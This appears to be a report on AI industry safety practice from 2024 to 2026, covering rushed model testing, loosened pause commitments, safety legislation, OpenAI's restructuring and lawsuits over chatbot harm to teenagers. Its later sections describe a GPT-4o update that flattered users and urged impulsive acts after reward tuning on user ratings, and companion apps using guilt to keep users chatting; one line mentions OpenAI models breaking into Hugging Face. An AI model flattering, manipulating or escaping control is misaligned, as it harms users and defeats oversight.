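On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. While accepting that trade secrets should stay protected, they asked companies to stop punishing criticism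 about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate public disclosure where no such channel existed.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the anonymous hotline it had created after the WilmerHale review. But reports to the hotline stay within the company, and the signatories wanted to be able to raise concerns with people whose income did not depend on OpenAI.

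### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that managers had pressed the safety team to finish before the launch on 13 May, and that invitations to the launch celebration had gone out before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

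OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had been sufficient but that the company was rethinking its approach because this was "just not the best way to do it". Both sides therefore agreed that the work had been rushed but disagreed about whether that had made it inadequate.

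OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google and that testers had worked 20-hour days. Its sources also said that a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI disputed this finding. OpenAI's system card, published in August, three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasive ability as a medium risk, low enough for release under the company's rules, and its other catastrophic risks as low. No catastrophe followed, but safety tests can only change a launch if there is time to act on a bad result, and OpenAI appears to have set the date first.

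### SB 1047

As staff left OpenAI, California's legislature was debating a bill that would have made some of AI companies' voluntary promises compulsory. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused harm such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

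| Company | Position in August 2024 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | Congress should regulate frontier models, and a state law would slow progress and drive engineers away |
| Meta | Against | Developers could be liable for what other people did with downloadable weights |
| Anthropic | Cautiously in favour, after amendments | The benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | In favour, according to Musk | Government should regulate AI like any other product that could harm the public |

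Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and got many of them. OpenAI's argument was consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to creating one, so in practice rejecting SB 1047 meant no binding rules for the time being. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table". More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter supporting the bill.

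Commercial interest alone cannot explain these positions, since Anthropic accepted the bill even though it sold the same kind of product as OpenAI. Musk's support is harder to interpret because he had warned about AI for a decade but was also competing with OpenAI and suing it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Altman had similarly told senators that he preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities. Wiener's supporters could answer that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, and that regulators can measure computing power before training ends, whereas abilities become clear only afterwards. California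 also had a lot to lose, since, as Newsom noted, it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

Investors soon pressed for changes to OpenAI's structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and making the nonprofit a separate charity with a large shareholding. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the charity would have lost its oversight of the business.

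OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The conversion, completed in October, abolished the cap on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

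Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. For example, if a new model looks dangerous and a rival is about to launch, they may not consider the sales they would lose by delaying. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

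These powers have two weaknesses. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and a launch date could be treated as an ordinary business matter. The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares that its board may choose to give up. The foundation would have to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

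Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later provided some evidence when he testified at Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the conversion, said he did not specify which models or why. The coalition found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own, and could not tell whether they knew of earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

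All but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano became the second exception in September 2026. The foundation's holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion on paper. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 answered to a nonprofit with a much smaller financial stake.

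Musk had asked a court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He accused the two men of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers said that the gifts came without conditions, that Musk himself had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to damage a competitor. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to the verdict form described by The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

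Anthropic chose a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trust's few trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold special shares that let them elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust does not own or run the business, and the company's directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside the public benefit, so the trust is less powerful on paper than OpenAI's board was in 2023. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust's gradual, limited role may make a sudden confrontation less likely. But if the trustees did force out a popular chief executive, they would face the same danger as OpenAI's directors, that the staff would follow him to a company with enough computing power to employ them.

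## Shorter safety tests and loosened commitments (2025 to summer 2026)

Safety tests and written promises give more direct evidence of how competition affects safety work than the fight over OpenAI's board, which was about who controlled the company. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety testing, and both OpenAI and Google released models without the usual safety report. By the summer of 2026, four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause.

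### How a launch date squeezes testing

When a company sets a launch date before its model is ready, any delay in training shortens testing unless the company moves the launch. Suppose the launch is eight weeks away, with six weeks planned for training and two for tests. A one-week overrun would lengthen training by 17% but cut testing time in half.

Testers can start sooner by using a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training, but the model may change after they test it. Short schedules especially affect outside testers, who often have to wait for the company to give them a working version. If they have time only for simple methods, they may miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find. The written report, called a system card, comes last and is the easiest part to postpone, because customers can use the model without reading it.

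Some tests take too long to keep up with model releases, even without a fixed release date. Anthropic (2026) said its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but stronger models become available before such studies finish.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that it gave testers only days with o3, a new model trained to reason at length before answering. Some had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in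 ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called this "reckless".

Eight anonymous people, whom the newspaper described as familiar with the matter, gave these testing times and complained that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on specialised data to see how much they could then help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee, also unnamed, said it was bad practice to test one version of a model and release another.

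Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", Outsource Accelerator reported. OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time, and that the checkpoints it tested were almost identical to the final models. It added that no common standard required the extra training.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent the six months before GPT-4's launch improving the model as well as testing it, while the "few days" are how long some testers had with a nearly finished model. Automated tests are also much faster than human testers, but they mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, and experts need time to think of new ones.

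METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The article at first suggested that METR had been given less time than before. A later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, said METR had not meant to compare o3 with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. METR therefore confirmed on the record that testing was short, but the claim that OpenAI had shortened it depends on the anonymous sources.

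OpenAI released both models that April. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that neither had reached the level of danger at which the company requires special safeguards. METR's comment makes that finding less certain, because weak tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

### DeepSeek and the argument for speed

The Chinese company DeepSeek had given American developers a new reason to hurry. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and let anyone download the weights. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

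R1 strengthened the case for releasing models quickly in two ways. It suggested that the leaders' advantage was smaller than many people had assumed, so a company could lose its lead by delaying a few months. It also weakened the case for waiting to add safeguards, because people who wanted to misuse a model could soon download a similar one and remove its restrictions. This second argument only applies to dangers that the downloadable model already poses, so delaying the release of a model with a new dangerous ability still protects people.

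Altman's remark shows that DeepSeek affected OpenAI's release dates, but not that DeepSeek affected the tests. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) linked the shorter tests to DeepSeek in particular, while The Decoder's account of the same Financial Times report named Meta, Google and xAI as OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI was competing with all four, and the evidence does not show which mattered most.

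### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. Google did not answer directly when asked whether it had given the model to American or British government testers.

The card appeared about three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Fortune that it lacked key results, such as how the model responded when testers tried to trick it into giving instructions for bioweapons. He thought Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to publish results only once the model was available to all users. Google was still calling the model a "preview", although people could already use it. In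 August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind said it was keeping its commitments.

If Bankston's second explanation is right, Google tested the model on time and was late only in telling the public. Competition would then have damaged transparency rather than testing. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model on time, which is a good reason to want the card on the day of release.

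OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it began selling to software developers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, thought the model's improved performance made a report more important. TechCrunch also listed two earlier lapses. OpenAI had released its research tool, deep research, weeks before publishing its system card, and in December 2024 it had published a safety report with test results from a different version of the model than the one it released.

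OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since GPT-4.1 was not its strongest model, but customers also face other risks. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated tests on a financial advice chatbot it had built with GPT-4.1. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that SplxAI found the chatbot three times as likely as one built on GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and its first trials used instructions written for the older model. Instructions written from scratch with OpenAI's advice worked better, but took the team four or five hours to get right. A system card could have warned customers that they might need to rewrite their instructions.

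### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the day after it launched GPT-4.1. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

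The revision added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a model with High capability or above in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back that up.

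The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if people can get around it by using another company's model. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, while a rival blocks 20. Most people OpenAI turns away can get help from the rival, so OpenAI's stricter filter prevents little harm. The argument is weaker for the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, because each poorly controlled model adds to the danger, whatever other companies have released.

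The conditions also let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. In this example, it could block only 30 requests in 100 and still be more protective than its rival, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not risen much. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception. OpenAI presented the requirement to stay more protective than its rival as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The requirement does set a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on what the least careful company does.

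Two other changes affected what OpenAI tests. First, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded an internal limit for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Second, it said that models fine-tuned from an earlier one that had not reached High capability would not normally need extra safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models were necessary, but wanted the company to be clearer that it had dropped an earlier commitment.

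OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models more often than ever and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers gets these tests, while experts carry out slower investigations when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for them. OpenAI's statement agrees with part of the Financial Times report, so that part does not rest on anonymous sources alone. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the faster tests are good enough.

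### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in PC Gamer. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

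Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further and ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and release in some circumstances if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could double the speed of AI progress.

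| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

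A race is most dangerous in the last situation. Anthropic's old promise also covered that situation, unless the company used the exception in the promise's footnote. The new commitments resemble the 2013 race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic gave several reasons for loosening this safety promise. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier, though it acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet reliably protect a model's weights from the most capable state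 hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. They asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, but the objection still has force because a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic's best reply is that it could have kept the promise in name by making the higher safety levels easy to meet. It said it preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

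The new policy is stricter in other ways. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

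Anthropic revised the text four more times by July. In April, it added that it might also pause in circumstances not covered by its commitments, but did not promise to. In July, it clarified when a model counts as highly capable. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway acceleration. Its duty to delay may therefore begin later than a reader of the February text would have expected.

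Companies copied each other's good practices, and may have copied exceptions too. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped when it spoke of a race to the top. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own safety reports and credited Meta's as a source for its criteria. Anthropic had also written an exception for cases where rivals were careless, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar one.

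### Scoring the companies

The most detailed recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from safety tests to whistleblower protection. It also sent a questionnaire to nine companies, and five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

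| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control future AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, where reviewers found that almost no company had truly independent experts check its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed this timing, so others may have done the same or worse.

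The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further, saying in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new commitments do not quite support this. They allow a company to accept more risk because of its rivals, but OpenAI may do so only if overall risk barely rises, and Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risk.

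Small differences in the scores mean little. The reviewers chose their own weights, and since the winter edition the institute has added one reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. OpenAI, which missed a C+ by 0.02, may have slipped for those reasons alone. The institute also could not check companies' claims, so a company that does not publish its work may score worse than one that does less but publishes it. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it is not neutral about whether companies should promise to pause. Its finding about weakened promises is still solid for OpenAI and Anthropic, because anyone can compare the published texts.

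An earlier audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025), used public conduct to score how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments from 2023 and later. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, so a company can keep most of its promises and still loosen the most burdensome ones. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, though companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security.

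### When companies hold back

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute's report says that companies judged such abilities too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone in the same half-year, but it still gave up revenue by limiting Mythos to a few users.

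However, the restriction is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do under heavier pressure. The company could keep developing stronger models while it withheld this one. An attack using Mythos could also have hurt the large businesses that buy Anthropic's products, which gave the company an added commercial reason to be cautious. In two later cases, the US government was more cautious than the developers. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

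Anthropic's old policy had also changed the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it was not certain its models had crossed the threshold. It later said the policy had pushed it to develop better filters, and their cost had been reasonable. Companies seem more willing to keep a safety promise when doing so lets them continue selling the model.

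Business customers push AI companies towards reliability, because a bank whose chatbot gives clients bad advice can switch suppliers. But as Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019, customers have little reason to punish harm to bystanders. Pressure from customers will therefore probably improve testing for everyday errors more than testing for catastrophes.

Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm to other people. Families had sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they linked to chatbots, and the number of such cases was growing. Insurers could extend this pressure to more companies by charging careless ones more. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, which also gives it a reason to be careful.

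### Making disclosure compulsory

When Google and OpenAI released models without safety reports in spring 2025, no American law required them to publish any. California introduced a requirement with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

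The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those duties with fines in August 2026.

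The possible penalties differ greatly between California and the EU. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be around $1 billion for OpenAI, based on its expected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion. A California fine alone is unlikely to decide a launch date, but a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could help people suing it.

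These laws seem to have encouraged companies to put more in writing. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it assessed, including xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. Under SB 53, it would probably be illegal to release a new frontier model weeks before its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53 does much less to stop companies from loosening their promises. A company must follow its framework but may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law could even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises little has less to violate. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so its voluntary policy can go further than the law requires without every goal in it becoming a legal obligation.

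Readers of published reports also cannot tell whether testers had enough time, or whether managers would have delayed the launch if the results had been bad. Someone working inside the company could see both, which is one argument for the embedded evaluators that companies and governments began to discuss in the summer of 2026.

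## Products built to hold attention, and the harm to some users (2024 to 2026)

AI companies also earn money by keeping customers. A subscriber who stops enjoying a chatbot can cancel, and a free user who stops opening it will not see adverts or start paying. Companies therefore have a reason to make their chatbots agreeable, even when a less agreeable answer would do the user more good. This pressure on safety would exist even if companies were not racing to release products before their rivals.

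### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model pursuing human approval single-mindedly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

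The problem came from post-training, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Giving users' ratings more weight can make the combined score favor flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI believed that something similar had happened when several changes that looked good separately combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

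OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Automated tests generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update despite their impressions because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

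By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the fault. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to let behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when trial results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement, invite some users to try versions early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

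OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it describes a technical mistake and does not discuss revenue. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that this had counted in its favour. It also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had told staff that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had said in August that it did not judge success by time spent in the app, but did pay attention to whether people came back, which it took as a sign that the product was useful. People often do return because a product is useful, but they also return to things that flatter them, and a count of returning users does not distinguish between these reasons.

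Some customers wanted the warmth of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less warm, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Character.AI

Character.AI's whole product was conversation with invented characters, some of them romantic partners, and many of its users were teenagers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the start-up after leaving Google, where they had been engineers on LaMDA. In August 2024 Google rehired them and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology.

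In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to create emotional dependence and had released them to children without proper safeguards. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered what its chatbot wrote. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling made it easier for other families to sue, but the judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

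On 7 January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, so no court will now decide that question in her case (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the agreements still needed court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms. Companies settle both strong and weak claims, so the agreement is little evidence of who was right. In November 2025 Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

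A 2025 study of companion apps by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder) and two colleagues examined 1,200 occasions on which users said goodbye to a chatbot. In about two cases in five, the apps replied with a tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with American adults, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. One app in the study, built to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a chatbot does not have to behave this way. The study does not show that anyone designed the replies deliberately, since a model may also learn them from training on what keeps people talking.

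Character.AI held users' attention but did not make a profit from it. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions its legal troubles. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that it was still losing a lot of cash after making the product worse for its users. The lawsuits probably contributed to the collapse, but the company was losing money on its ordinary business and could have failed without them.

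A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court must still approve both sales, and hearings are set for 7 and 8 December.

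The most valuable asset in the sale of Character.AI may be its users' years of intimate conversations. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling users' data, and Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of them. Character.AI replies that it is not selling to a data broker and that chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer.

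### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. It was the first suit of its kind against the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family when he spoke about his mental health and had encouraged him towards suicide. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for money, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025).

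Adam died about two weeks before the flattering update, so the case concerns the ordinary GPT-4o rather than the version OpenAI withdrew. The lawyers' claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o has some support, because the company squeezed its testing for catastrophic risks into a week. But those tests covered dangers such as help with weapons, and spending longer on them might not have revealed how the model would treat a distressed teenager over months of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and would strengthen its protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

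In court OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint had quoted his chats selectively. Both sides' accounts could be accurate but incomplete. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies, and the conversations could have made an earlier illness worse, though a jury would have to decide whether they did.

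The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge joined it with 11 others in one California proceeding and put them all on hold until another judge took charge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported joining the cases and Matthew Raine opposed it. In August the new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These rulings were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

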